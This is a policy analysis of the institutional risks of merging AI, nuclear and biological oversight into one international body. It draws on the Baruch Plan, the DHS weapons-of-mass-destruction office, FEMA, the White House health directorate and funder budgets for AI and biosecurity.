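# The institutional risks of putting AI, nuclear and biological oversight in one international body

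## What a single body would merge, and four ways it could fail

Governments oversee nuclear technology, dangerous biology and artificial intelligence (AI) through separate international bodies, which differ in their members, rules and powers. People occasionally propose consolidation, which means placing oversight of several hazards under one institution with a single governing board, budget and secretariat (permanent staff). No such institution exists for these three hazards, so arguments about what could go wrong with one rest on evidence from mergers that governments have tried elsewhere, treaty bodies that stalled, and the agencies that a merger would absorb.

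The best known of those agencies is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its safeguards are inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, deals with outbreaks whatever their cause. Members must pay it assessed contributions, but it also depends heavily on voluntary contributions from members and foundations, often given for a named purpose.

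A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, covers biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Its members review it at conferences, usually every five years, and a small UN team, the Implementation Support Unit, supports them in between. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reports that the unit had three staff in 2019, while the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and some €70 million a year. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention, and it took defectors to expose it, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

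AI has the newest institutions. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Neither can carry out inspections. A merger would thus have to combine an inspectorate, a health agency, a treaty with almost no staff, and two forums for advice and discussion.

### Degrees of consolidation

"One body" could mean any of four arrangements. In the loosest, separate organisations share resources such as analysts or a laboratory, and each keeps its own board. An umbrella office goes further, with one head who coordinates the work while each organisation keeps its mandate, the tasks and powers that states have legally given it. Consolidation proper means one board and one budget, so the same delegates decide on reactors, pathogens and AI models, and money can move between the three areas. A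 single treaty goes furthest, because a state must accept the obligations on all three hazards or stay out altogether.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, also treat centralisation as a matter of degree. They put trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), near the centralised end and the environment, with its hundreds of overlapping agreements, towards the decentralised end. The degree matters because, if the arrangement works badly, a treaty that dozens of parliaments have ratified is much harder to undo than a pool of shared staff.

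### Who has proposed what

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented what became known as the Baruch Plan. The Commission's brief from the General Assembly covered atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but Baruch proposed controls only for atomic energy. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. Baruch hoped that states that had learned to control the atom might later control biological and gas weapons too.

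Baruch's delegation privately considered taking up other weapons sooner and decided against it. The US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion that August between Baruch's team and senior officers. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that adding other weapons at that point would make the problem "hopelessly complicated" and wanted to take them up later. Admiral Turner expected endless trouble over definitions. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, worried that because nobody knew an effective way to control biological warfare, the United States could offer only "a mere convention" on it, which the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, might turn to his advantage. Gromyko's counter-proposal for atomic weapons was a ban with very little control behind it. Hancock's worry applies to any merger today. If one body oversees both a hazard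 that nobody can inspect and one that inspectors can measure, the looser regime may become the model for the stricter one.

Others also favored separate handling, though their reasons vary in quality. The US Department of State's 1947 position paper, *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*, argued for keeping atomic energy apart from conventional arms. It said that the atom was urgent and technically peculiar, that it deserved the full time of one UN organ, and that joining the two subjects would slow the atomic solution. The paper also openly stated a tactical aim, to preserve a clear public record of Soviet obstruction, so its case is partly advocacy for one side. Sweden, which had less at stake, also wanted separate handling. According to the record of the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), its delegate, who broadly supported the American plan, held that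 atomic and biological weapons raised such different questions that one commission should not examine both.

By then the plan had almost no chance of being adopted. Ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission had voted for it in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust between the superpowers and negotiators on both sides who had come to treat the talks as propaganda. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the outcome to the plan's breadth or narrowness. The United States later reversed its position on separation and in 1950 proposed a consolidated disarmament commission. The General Assembly set up that commission in 1952, but it produced no control treaty either.

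Proposals from the past fifteen years start from the general risk of catastrophe, and most would grant much weaker powers. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, published by the think tank IEET, Wilson and Baum (2013) proposed one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering that left out nuclear weapons. They considered giving the work to the UN Environment Programme, but found that AI and engineered viruses seemed to fall outside its mandate, and called a new body "perhaps the best option". *World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks*, a 2018 entry on the Global Challenges Foundation's website, went further and proposed one agency to research, monitor and manage global and existential risks and the related technologies.

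Three years later, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the former Costa Rican president Oscar Arias were among the signatories of an open letter to the UN Secretary-General about creating an Office of Strategic Threats (The Millennium Project, *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research*, 2021). They asked only for a feasibility study. The office would coordinate research on ten threats, including nuclear war, pandemics, weapons from synthetic biology, loss of control over AI, asteroids and particle accelerator accidents. Others have sketched an expert panel on catastrophic risks, modelled on the UN's climate panel, that would write reports but have no powers. Secretary-General António Guterres's own ideas from 2021 were similarly modest. They included a Futures Lab that would report regularly on catastrophic risks, according to *Major UN report discusses existential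 risk and future generations (summary)*.

Most of the better-known calls for a strong new institution concern AI alone. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that any effort to build superintelligence above a certain capability would need an international authority able to inspect systems and require audits, and Guterres, as TIME reported, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Both borrowed the IAEA's design without suggesting that the IAEA oversee AI or that the new agency take over nuclear inspection. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, also only for AI: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a joint safety research project. The paper leaves open whether governments should found new institutions or adapt old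 ones.

Of these, only the Office of Strategic Threats, the expert panel, the Futures Lab and the World Agency cover nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and only the World Agency was meant to manage the risks as well as study them. Few people advocate the strong form of consolidation, in which one board would oversee inspectors of reactors, laboratories and data centres, but the arguments for it are better than its limited support suggests.

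### The case for merging

Separate bodies each need their own secretariat, meetings, reporting forms and experts. Cihon and colleagues find that in environmental law, where the overlap of agreements is called "treaty congestion", the cost of travelling to many forums and reporting to many secretariats keeps poorer states and civil society from participating fully. The same would be true of AI, nuclear and biological oversight. The IAEA is in Vienna, the WHO and the BWC are in Geneva, and much of the UN's other business is in New York, so a foreign ministry that can spare two diplomats for the whole subject cannot follow it all. Every organisation that takes up AI must also compete for scarce machine learning specialists.

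A large institution also tends to have more authority. The WTO has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Where no institution has that kind of authority, treaties can work against each other for decades. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These don't damage the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to phase them down until nearly thirty years later. A new AI agency would start with no standing on its own, but it might inherit some as part of an institution that already sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

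A single body could also close gaps between existing mandates. Rhodes and Kemp conclude that no central body has the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or even to foresee them. Some of the worst dangers span two mandates. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI systems could already devise dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology. The WHO has no authority over AI models, and the UN's AI panel has none over laboratories. One institution could treat an AI-designed pathogen as a single problem, and could lend the BWC's tiny unit the lawyers, scientists and computing staff it has never had.

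This last argument seems the strongest. A merger would save some money, but very little where it matters most, because the BWC's secretariat has only three people. It would still supply staff and attention, but the BWC's deepest problem is that it lacks a verification system. States tried to negotiate one and failed in the early 2000s, and a merger would not by itself change the minds of the governments that stood in the way.

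### The trade-offs that Cihon, Maas and Kemp describe

Cihon and colleagues weigh these advantages, political power and efficient participation, against two drawbacks. Centralised institutions tend to be slow and brittle, and they sharpen the choice between broad membership and deep commitments. Two further considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour or count against centralisation, depending on the institution's design. The paper asks whether to centralise AI governance, so its reasoning needs some care when applied to the larger question of combining AI with nuclear and biological oversight.

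As evidence of slowness, they cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to cut tariffs by 26%; in the round that began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38%. This comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. But it also suggests that negotiating over three hazards at once would be slow.

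Brittleness is the danger that an institution fails because it cannot adapt. The features that make it stable also make it hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s, and a single institution gives lobbyists a single target. Separate bodies fail completely only if all of them fail at once. Brittleness may not be inevitable, however. Sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and a modular structure can all help, though much depends on whether the founders include them from the start.

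Treaties have long faced a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules drive states away. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate chose pledges with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Merging oversight of AI, nuclear and biological hazards would worsen this trade-off if it were done through a single treaty. A government can now accept nuclear inspectors while refusing to open its AI companies to foreigners. Under a single treaty, it would have to accept both or reject both.

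Forum shopping means choosing the venue that suits one's interests. Rich states moved the issue of intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally into the WTO, despite protests from poorer states. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when talks in the established forum dragged on, and they won a treaty banning the weapons. A consolidated body would make it harder for a powerful state to move an issue to a forum with no real power, but it would also leave no alternative when its own talks stall.

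Their main warning is therefore that locking in a bad structure might be worse than fragmentation, because an ineffective institution that persists blocks better ones, and its public failure could discredit the next attempt. A well-designed central body "covering a set of coherent issues" could still be an improvement. They add that centralising can spread scarce political attention thinner and move discussion away from bodies with experience. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, also draws on security regimes and makes the same recommendations.

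Nuclear, biological and AI oversight may not form a coherent set. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead in AI; that nuclear tests and supply chains are easier to monitor; and that AI is already used across the economy, so controls would disrupt far more. An inspector trained to account for uranium would bring little to a data centre except experience of dealing with reluctant hosts. That experience has some value, but it is a reason to share staff rather than a board.

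### Four risks and how to test them

Agenda crowding occurs when one hazard takes money, staff or leaders' attention from the others that the same body handles. The usual fear is that AI, as the newest and most fashionable subject, would take resources from the rest. Attention can suffer as soon as there is an umbrella office, because its head has limited time, but money can move freely only once there is a common budget. The standard remedy is ring-fencing, a legal or budget rule that stops money or staff for one task being moved to another. Evidence for crowding would be a fall in the actual sums, posts or meeting time for an older hazard after a new one joined it, with no similar fall in comparable bodies that stayed separate. A smaller share of a growing total would not show crowding, and if the new hazard brought in money that also benefited the older work, that would count against the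 fear. The little evidence on attention suggests that an established hazard can also crowd out others. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, found that nuclear war accounted for 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks in UN documents, though the count is small and predates the recent surge of interest in AI.

A single point of failure is a part whose loss disables the whole system because nothing else does its work. A merged body might lose its main funder, suffer a long leadership dispute, or lose a major power's trust over one hazard and, with it, access on all three. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that planners considered this risk in the 1946 State Department study on which Baruch built. They intended to spread the Authority's plants across many countries so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the Authority collapsed.

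The arithmetic favours separate bodies less than the metaphor implies. Suppose that any such institution, merged or not, has a 10% chance of breaking down in a given decade, and that separate ones break down independently. Three separate bodies then have a 27% chance that at least one fails and a 0.1% chance that all do. With a merged body, there is a 10% chance of losing oversight of all three hazards and a 90% chance of losing none. The average number of hazards left without oversight is 0.3 in both cases. The objection therefore holds only if losing all three at once is worse than losing them one by one, or if a surviving body can cover for a failed one. Cases in which a surviving body took over a failed one's work would support the objection. Cases in which one cause, such as a large donor leaving, brought down several separate bodies would weaken it, because being separate did not protect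 them.

The third risk is delay caused by the consensus rule, which lets any one member state block a decision by objecting. A merged body could vote instead, but if it kept the consensus rule, merging would let a state with a grievance about nuclear inspections hold up a decision on AI until it got its way. Baruch argued against the veto on the grounds that "to delay may be to die", and AI also leaves little time for delay. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Over the five years between two review conferences, it would fall by a factor of roughly 300, so a threshold that covered a handful of companies at one conference might have to cover thousands of actors by the next. Decisions that most members wanted but one or two blocked would be evidence for this risk, especially if the dispute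 was about something else. Evidence against it would be voting bodies that turned out to be just as slow, or consensus bodies whose members regularly found a way round the objector.

Turf resistance, finally, is when an existing body, or the states and ministries behind it, tries to keep its mandate, budget or staff. It occurs mostly before a merger, because the people who would lose from the merger are often the ones who must consent to it. They may block it outright, or agree to a version in which every old unit survives under a new name. Turf resistance is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. Groves and the Swedish delegate opposed combining weapons in one negotiation, but on the record they were objecting to the complexity of the subject and had no office of their own to protect. Better evidence would be an agency that fought to keep a task it did poorly, or a merger that ministries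 made meaningless to save their budgets. An agency that willingly handed over work would be evidence against turf resistance. Turf fights also occur between separate bodies. Cihon and colleagues trace those among environmental treaties to the lack of any central authority over them, so a fight over mandates is a reason to oppose a merger only if the merger makes it worse.

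## Mergers of nuclear, biological and disaster offices in the US government

The US government has already combined nuclear and biological work on a small scale. From December 2017 to April 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, with one head and one budget, to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The office bought detectors, trained local police and health officials, and assessed threats, but it did not carry out inspections. Auditors followed it for most of its existence, so its record is better documented than that of most mergers.

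### A merger without a comparison of costs and benefits

In 2013 Congress's appropriations committees told DHS to review its programmes on these weapons and consider merging them. The department proposed a single office in June 2015, but Congress then barred it from spending money on one until lawmakers had approved the plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the proposal. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2016), DHS had not compared the benefits of merging with the costs or fully assessed what problems a merger might create, and it had consulted few people outside the department.

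DHS declined to do the missing analysis, telling GAO that it would be duplicative, unnecessary and potentially disruptive. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. DHS had listed some goals for the first two years, but without an estimate of costs and benefits, there was no agreed standard for judging later whether the merger had been worthwhile.

DHS went ahead with the merger in December 2017, using a general legal power to reorganise its own offices, and Congress authorised the result a year later for five years. The merger abolished two offices. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, for which DHS had requested about $330 million for 2018, acquired radiation detectors and looked for gaps in the country's defences against nuclear smuggling. The Office of Health Affairs, for which DHS had requested about $111 million, handled biological and chemical threats. These figures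 come from GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), the fullest account of what followed the merger.

DHS accepted GAO's advice on how to carry out a merger. It set up a leadership team and at least 17 working groups, and required every employee to join a working group. Despite this consultation, GAO found in 2020 that morale was low and that there were doubts about whether some of the programmes worked.

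### Last place in the staff survey

In 2019 the new office came last of 403 federal offices in a ranking of the best places to work. It scored 37.6 on the government's index of employee engagement, while the next-lowest part of DHS, the border agency, scored 57.1. DHS has had poor morale since it opened, which explains some of the office's low score but not a gap of almost 20 points.

Managers blamed much of it on a clash of professional cultures. The nuclear office had worked mainly with physicists and police and concentrated on finding and stopping weapons, while the health office had worked with public health officials and concentrated on preparing for and responding to an attack. Some employees could not see how the two missions fitted together. Former health staff told GAO that they felt "largely subsumed" under the nuclear office's leadership and could not get their best practices adopted.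 They also described the reorganisation as top-down, despite the working groups.

Another reason employees gave was frequent changes in leadership. The office had three assistant secretaries in its first few years, each with a different idea of its purpose. In *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland*, Rasicot (2022) told senators that he had been acting head for more than two years in total. Such turnover would harm any office, but it probably did more harm here because employees were still waiting for somebody to define their mission, so they couldn't carry on without stable leadership as easily as staff in an older office.

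The office recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2020. The share of employees who said they knew how their work related to the agency's goals rose from 45% to 75%, and the share satisfied with the information they got from management rose from 14% to 60%. Even so, the office came 403rd out of 411 in the 2020 ranking. In December 2023, the sponsor of a bill to extend the office's life was still complaining of "dwindling employee morale" (Congressional Record, 2023).

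### What each side lost, and what improved

The clearest loss on the nuclear side was the old nuclear office's regular assessment of gaps in the country's ability to detect nuclear and radiological material, which no other agency produced. Officials at the Department of Defense and the border agency told GAO that these assessments helped them decide where to focus. The merged office kept assessing threats but stopped analysing the gaps, because its leaders at the time thought the earlier analyses were good enough. Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture* reported that Rasicot later acknowledged the lapse and said he was bringing the work back. According to GAO, the office completed a procedure for annual gap analyses only in July 2025 and made it part of its yearly budgeting, but Congress abolished the office nine months later.

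The nuclear side also had trouble replacing its radiation portal monitors, the large scanners that trucks and cargo containers pass through at ports. In 2016 the old office planned to install 150 to 250 new ones by 2020, but by early 2022 the merged office did not expect to finish until 2024. The new monitors were meant to reduce nuisance alarms, which harmless goods such as ceramics and fertiliser set off, and a DHS analysis had suggested a cut of up to 99%. In tests, however, they produced more nuisance alarms than the old ones. Border officials estimated that each new monitor would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning a day.

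The merger probably did not cause most of this. Tests had found defects that needed more than 100 corrections, a losing bidder had protested against a contract, and a government shutdown had added to the delay. The border agency also blamed requirements to detect threats it considered improbable. The merged office disagreed, saying the technical basis for those requirements dated from 2015, two years before the merger. The nuclear office had failed at something similar on its own. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* describes that office's four-year effort to develop an advanced monitor, which GAO estimated would cost over $2 billion to deploy. GAO thought the deployment plan had distracted the office from closing the gaps it had itself identified.

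One problem with the monitors was organisational. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the merged office, which bought the monitors, and the border agency, which used them, had no agreed plan for monitoring, maintaining and supporting those already in use. Combining nuclear with biological work did not address this division between buyer and user.

The health office brought with it BioWatch, a system that has sampled the air in more than 30 American cities and regions since 2003 for signs of a biological attack. Local staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, so detection can take up to 36 hours. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that DHS could not reliably say what the system could detect. DHS has repeatedly tried to replace or improve BioWatch, but it cancelled an automated version in April 2014, more than three years before the merger, and dropped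 another upgrade in 2018 as neither feasible nor affordable.

The merged office then tried a third approach, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which was to combine sensors with anomaly-detection software. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give a sensor signal in the same range as a biological weapon, and GAO's *Biodefense* notes that nobody had used such software to detect biological agents in a city. The department's management chief ordered a pause, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. A bipartisan commission had already said that BioWatch was a failure and that the attempts to replace it had failed or were failing, according to Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*. Since replacements failed both before and after the merger, the technology is a more likely cause than the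 merger.

The merged office lost almost all contact with its partners in chemical defence, the smallest of the areas. The health office had run a pilot scheme in five cities and counties until 2015. Officials who had taken part told GAO that they had not heard from the merged office since 2018, and they did not know that DHS had since written a chemical defence strategy. Local officials in other programmes also reported less contact. They said this was partly because the people they used to call had left after the merger. The merged office said that the pandemic had also made meetings difficult.

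Other work continued or grew. The nuclear programme for cities expanded from five areas to 13. The office bought more than 38,000 personal radiation detectors for federal agencies between 2019 and 2021, and helped pay for software that cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port. On the biological side, it sent out more than 635 surveillance reports in 2021 and ran over 100 exercises. The chemical strategy was a gain, because GAO had criticised the department in 2018 for poorly coordinated chemical programmes. By 2025 the office had carried out all four of GAO's 2022 recommendations, including regular meetings with local partners in every threat area.

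### Whether the nuclear side crowded out the health side

The nuclear office had three times the health office's money, and its people led the merged office, so agenda crowding should be easy to find here if it is a general danger, but the budget does not show it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists what each programme would receive when Congress broke up the merged office in 2026. The two plainly biological items, support for local biological detection and a national centre that tracks outbreaks, came to about $108 million, almost as much as the $111 million requested for the entire health office eight years earlier, even though some of that office's medical work had since moved elsewhere. All the other items together came to about $267 million, compared with $330 million for the old nuclear office.

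The comparison is rough because a budget request can differ from an appropriation, inflation reduced the value of both sums, and the $267 million includes overheads that both sides shared. But if the larger partner had been taking the smaller one's money, the figures should show the opposite.

The office gave less attention to its biological and chemical partners than to its nuclear ones. In 2021 it promised the cities in its nuclear programme two joint meetings a year, but it planned a single conference call with its biological partners and had no schedule for the chemical ones. The former health staff's complaint fits this pattern, and no item in the 2026 list is for chemical threats alone. Yet the nuclear side lost its gap analysis in the same years, with no sign that biology was the reason. The reorganisation and changes of leadership hurt both partners, and the smaller one also lost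 influence over how the office was run. An international body could therefore protect its biological division's budget and still give the division little say in how the body is run.

Lawmakers seem to have thought that health work suffered in the merger. In 2022, less than five years after the merger, DHS began to undo it by moving its chief medical officer out of the merged office to lead a new Office of Health Security. According to Gilmer's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul*, lawmakers had long wanted this change because they doubted the department's ability to deal with health threats.

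### One expiry date, then dispersal

In autumn 2023 the office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, held an "emotionally fraught" meeting with employees who faced losing their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023). That December, Congress let the five-year authorisation it had set in 2018 lapse, although the office kept operating. The office lost 24 people, about a tenth of its staff, between October and February, Federal News Network reported. It was a single point of failure, because one missed deadline unsettled the nuclear, biological and chemical programmes together.

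The Department of Homeland Security's 2026 spending law, enacted on 30 April 2026, dissolved the office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), the border agency received the portal monitors, the department's science directorate received the research, and its headquarters took over risk assessment and the outbreak centre. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received the largest share, about $217 million, including the training and the city programmes. The office had already shrunk from 249 employees in 2022 to 137 by March 2026.

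Most of the programmes thus outlived the office, which weakens the idea that losing a merged body means losing everything it did. They survived because Congress and the department had other agencies to give them to. If a world body had absorbed the existing nuclear and biological agencies, those agencies would not be there to take over its programmes. Congress was uneasy about the break-up and told DHS to appoint a coordinator for the whole subject and to explain within 90 days how it would avoid any "degradation" of the work. Coyle (2026), a specialist in chemical security, argued in the blog post *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator would greatly reduce the subject's influence in the department, but that giving the monitors to the agency that operates them made sense. The arrangement may not last, because the administration's budget request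 for 2027 would reunite most of the pieces inside the department's cybersecurity agency.

### FEMA and the shift to terrorism

FEMA, which coordinates federal help after disasters, had been through a much larger merger. It was an independent agency from 1979 until March 2003, when DHS absorbed it along with all or part of 21 others. The department's main purpose was to prevent terrorism, so work on floods and hurricanes now had to compete for attention with a newer and politically far more urgent subject. Some people fear that biosecurity will face the same competition from AI.

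DHS grants and exercises dealt mainly with terrorism. GAO reported in July 2005 that almost three of every four dollars in the department's grants for first responders went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 national planning scenarios were attacks, and its largest exercises also simulated attacks. FEMA rehearsed a catastrophic hurricane striking New Orleans in 2004, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, but some of the follow-up work stalled for lack of funds.

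These figures overstate the harm. Much of the terrorism money was new, and Congress would probably have spent it after 2001 wherever FEMA was placed in the government. Many skills are also useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities that DHS wanted local responders to have applied to every kind of disaster. The decisions about who controlled the grants are better evidence that terrorism crowded out other work. DHS gave several of FEMA's preparedness grants to an office that had come from the Justice Department and specialised in terrorism. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, protested in a 2003 memo that separating preparation from response would cut the agency off from its core work and damage its relations with the states. He was protecting his agency's authority, but Congress later agreed with him on this point.

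Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Two congressional committees reported on the government's response in 2006, a House committee in February with *A Failure of Initiative* and the Senate's homeland security committee in May with *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*. Neither treated FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security as the main cause of the failures. The House committee faulted every level of government. It found that the city and the state had ordered evacuation too late, the secretary of homeland security had been slow to use his powers, and FEMA lacked enough trained and experienced staff. The senators blamed years of unheeded warnings, bad decisions in the days around the storm, failed systems and a lack of leadership. They especially criticized Michael Brown, FEMA's director, who had little background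 in emergency management before joining the agency and who bypassed the secretary, his superior, during the crisis.

Two comparisons help to separate the effect of the merger from these other causes. FEMA had also failed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, so independence evidently did not guarantee competence. It then recovered under an experienced director, James Lee Witt, without changing its place in government. The Coast Guard, which entered DHS on the same day as FEMA, rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina, and both inquiries praised it. The comparison is uneven because the Coast Guard had its own boats, aircraft and military discipline. But the department's founding law also had a clause protecting the Coast Guard's missions and assets from diversion to other uses, and FEMA had no such protection.

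Budget cuts had also begun before the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security. In 2001 the Bush administration moved to end Project Impact, a FEMA programme that helped communities prepare for disasters. The problems the merger most plausibly added were the split between preparation and response, another layer between FEMA's director and the president, and a struggle over grants that took up the leadership's time.

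### Ring-fencing by statute

Several members of Congress wanted to make FEMA independent again. The senators who had investigated Katrina instead proposed replacing it with a stronger agency inside DHS that would have the same kind of protection as the Coast Guard. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, signed in October 2006, kept FEMA's name and adopted much of the senators' approach.

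The act requires DHS to keep FEMA as a distinct entity. The secretary may not substantially reduce the agency's responsibilities or capability without a new law. The secretary also may not divert its assets or functions to the lasting use of another part of the department. The act returned most of the preparedness work and the grants to FEMA. It also set requirements for the agency's leadership, which a funding rule cannot do. The head of FEMA must have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience, advises the president directly on emergency management, and may make recommendations to Congress.

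Another clause exempts FEMA from the secretary's general power to reorganise the department, which DHS used in 2017 to create the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The nuclear and health offices had no such exemption, so the department could abolish them before Congress legislated. The equivalent for an international merger would be a founding treaty that names each division and bars the director from dissolving it.

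The act has protected FEMA's structure better than its money. It restricts transfers of funds only by requiring the secretary to follow the annual spending laws. In 2019, DHS used this freedom to move $155 million from FEMA's disaster fund to immigration enforcement, a few weeks before the peak of the hurricane season. The act also has not prevented FEMA from shrinking. Its workforce fell from 24,348 in September 2024 to 21,117 in March 2026, and the 2027 budget request contains the fewest permanent posts in a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service. These reductions came from an administration that wanted a smaller FEMA, and it could have made them even if FEMA had been independent.

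Congress has protected FEMA more effectively through its yearly budget votes than through the act. For 2026 the administration asked for $2.6 billion for FEMA's grants and training, and Congress provided $3.8 billion, of which only $138 million came from the dissolved weapons office. This protection depends on someone outside the organisation monitoring its accounts and controlling its money. In an international body the members would have to do that, and those who pay most might be the ones who want to move the funds.

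### The White House health security directorate

A third, much smaller merger took place within the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The Obama administration had created a directorate there for global health security and biodefence after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In May 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged it into a new directorate for counterproliferation and biodefence, which also covered arms control and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had led the health work, left the council.

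The change drew little attention until the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the first head of the old directorate, wrote in the *Washington Post* that its closure had left the White House with no clear structure for overseeing the response, and that the country had lost valuable time. She described the office's job as noticing outbreaks early and pushing the rest of the government to act. Her objection is a version of agenda crowding. Officials who also handle missiles and arms treaties have less time for a cluster of pneumonia cases, and no senior official works only on epidemics.

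Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate from 2018 to 2019, replied in the same newspaper three days later. He denied that anyone had dissolved the office. He argued that the council's staff had grown too large, and that the three subjects overlapped so much that the directorate was stronger with their experts working together. Biodefence staff had stayed on, and the administration had published a national biodefence strategy in September 2018, after the merger.

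Both had a personal stake, since each was defending an office they had led. Morrison is right that the expertise was not lost, and a biological attack does raise questions that weapons and disease specialists need to answer together. But his argument fits deliberate attacks better than natural epidemics, which have little to do with arms control. The choice of leaders also followed the pattern of the Homeland Security merger. Morrison had come from defence policy in Congress, and his successor, Anthony Ruggiero, was a specialist in sanctions and North Korea. Health had become one of several subjects under a director who had made his career in other fields.

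Whether this changed the course of the pandemic is much less certain. The most damaging early failure in the United States was a faulty test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A separate directorate would not have made the test work, though it might have noticed the problem sooner and pressed for alternatives. It would still have needed a president willing to listen, and intelligence and health officials were already warning the White House in January and February 2020. Poor leadership could have produced much the same result under either arrangement.

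President Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. In 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office by law, so that no president or adviser could merge it into another unit, and the office opened in 2023. But the law could not make a president fill the office's posts, and by mid-2025, according to press reports, the second Trump administration had left it with almost no staff.

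## Whether AI takes money and attention from biosecurity: funders that support both

A few private grantmakers fund both AI and biosecurity work from one budget. They are the closest test of whether AI crowds out biosecurity, because the same leaders are responsible for both causes and can move money between them within weeks. Two have published enough to allow a comparison: Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

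Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both make AI and biosecurity compete for money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation has historically tried to spend so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one of its funds as in any other, and to shift money when it does not. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software uses those estimates to allocate grants. If the total were fixed, a sudden increase in good AI projects would move money from biosecurity under either method. The board of a merged international body would react more slowly because its members negotiate the budget, so any crowding out of biosecurity should appear sooner at a grantmaker.

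### Falling shares and falling amounts

| Funder and year | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion (projected for the full year) | over $150 million (part of the year) | 13%, but the periods differ |
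| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $15.0 million | $0.6 million | 4% |
| *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025 | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | 8% |

From 2024 to 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI budget grew by $183 million, about five times as much as its biosecurity budget, which grew by $35 million. But both budgets slightly more than doubled, so biosecurity kept its share. The figures come from the funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), where AI means technical safety research, security and building up the field.

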